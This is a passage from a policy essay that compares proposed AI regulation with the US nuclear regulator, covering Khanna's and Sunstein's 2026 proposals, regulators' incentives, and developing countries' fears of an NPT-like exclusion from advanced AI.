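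A new rule from an AI regulator would probably cost a developer far less than a new nuclear rule cost the owner of a half-built reactor, because engineers can change software without tearing out concrete. Delay would probably hurt an AI developer more than a reactor owner, because a model may lead its field for a few months while a reactor can run for 60 years.

A regulator also has lopsided incentives. The public will blame it for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for the extra air pollution from coal after it rejects a plant. An AI agency would be similarly tempted to reject a model that might have helped find new medicines. These incentives are a better argument against copying the NRC than the history of reactor orders.

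Legislators can also partly answer this argument. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In June 2026 an NRC official said that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

### The proposals of 2026

On 10 September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna 2026). Developers would have to get containment measures certified in advance, including kill switches and a requirement for human permission before a system rewrites itself. Releasing an uncertified model would be a crime. He also wanted to require insurance for AI agents on the open internet, similar to the insurance American reactor owners have to buy.

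The competition argument best fits plans like Khanna's September list, which would make developers wait for a certificate and buy insurance, with no exemption for small ones. Later that month, he planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*).

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, was more cautious. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), he named the NRC first among his precedents and proposed a commission of perhaps five members. It could investigate companies, require reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He left open whether it should grant licences and whether AI companies should fund it.

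He also suggested that the commission should generally weigh costs against benefits when it makes rules. This would be a departure from the NRC, which a 1987 court ruling bars from considering cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires. Having to count the cost of delay would help counter the bias towards refusal. But Sunstein did not say how the commission should value a small chance of catastrophe, and the result would depend largely on that value.

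Some of the studies that Hatz reviewed also use the NRC as a model, mainly for a single outside overseer with deep technical knowledge. Several propose splitting the work between private auditors, who would check companies' governance and security under public supervision, and a public body, which would run the tests most critical to safety. This might shorten the queue, but it would revive the concern about who pays the auditors.

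### Countries that fear being shut out

Governments make their own version of the competition argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, warn that a club of advanced states controlling AI could divide the world much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did.

India has the longest history of this complaint. Its foreign policy establishment has called the NPT "nuclear apartheid", and after India's 1974 nuclear test the main suppliers formed a group that restricted its access to nuclear technology for more than 30 years. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in poorer countries that lack computing power, skilled people and data. He did not mention the nuclear order, so the connection is an inference, though a natural one. India has not rejected safety rules, since it signed the ministers' statement on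 severe risks in Seoul.

China states the objection more directly. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China has an obvious interest in making this argument, because American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. China is also one of the five countries that the NPT privileges as nuclear-weapon states.

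Many other governments share the concern about access, whatever they think of China's motives. In July 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. That September, the UN's expert panel reported that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

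The United States has since given them more reason to worry. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule of January 2025 capped how many chips India, Poland, Switzerland and Israel could buy. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied to every foreign user, so a country whose hospital software relied on those models would have lost access to them immediately.

Researchers have proposed sharing AI's benefits as the answer, as in Chips for Peace. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further with their "NPT+" proposal, which would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of other countries, with agreed norms for its use and a way to share its benefits.

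Neither plan fully removes the inequality, because a country that receives benefits still depends on those who provide them. The NPT had the same weakness, since it promised civilian technology but suppliers often refused to sell uranium enrichment equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that cannot get it elsewhere. A similar reserve for AI might hold copies of capable models, with enough chips to run them, outside any one supplier's control. Those copies would soon fall behind the frontier, and someone would still have to decide which models were safe to include.
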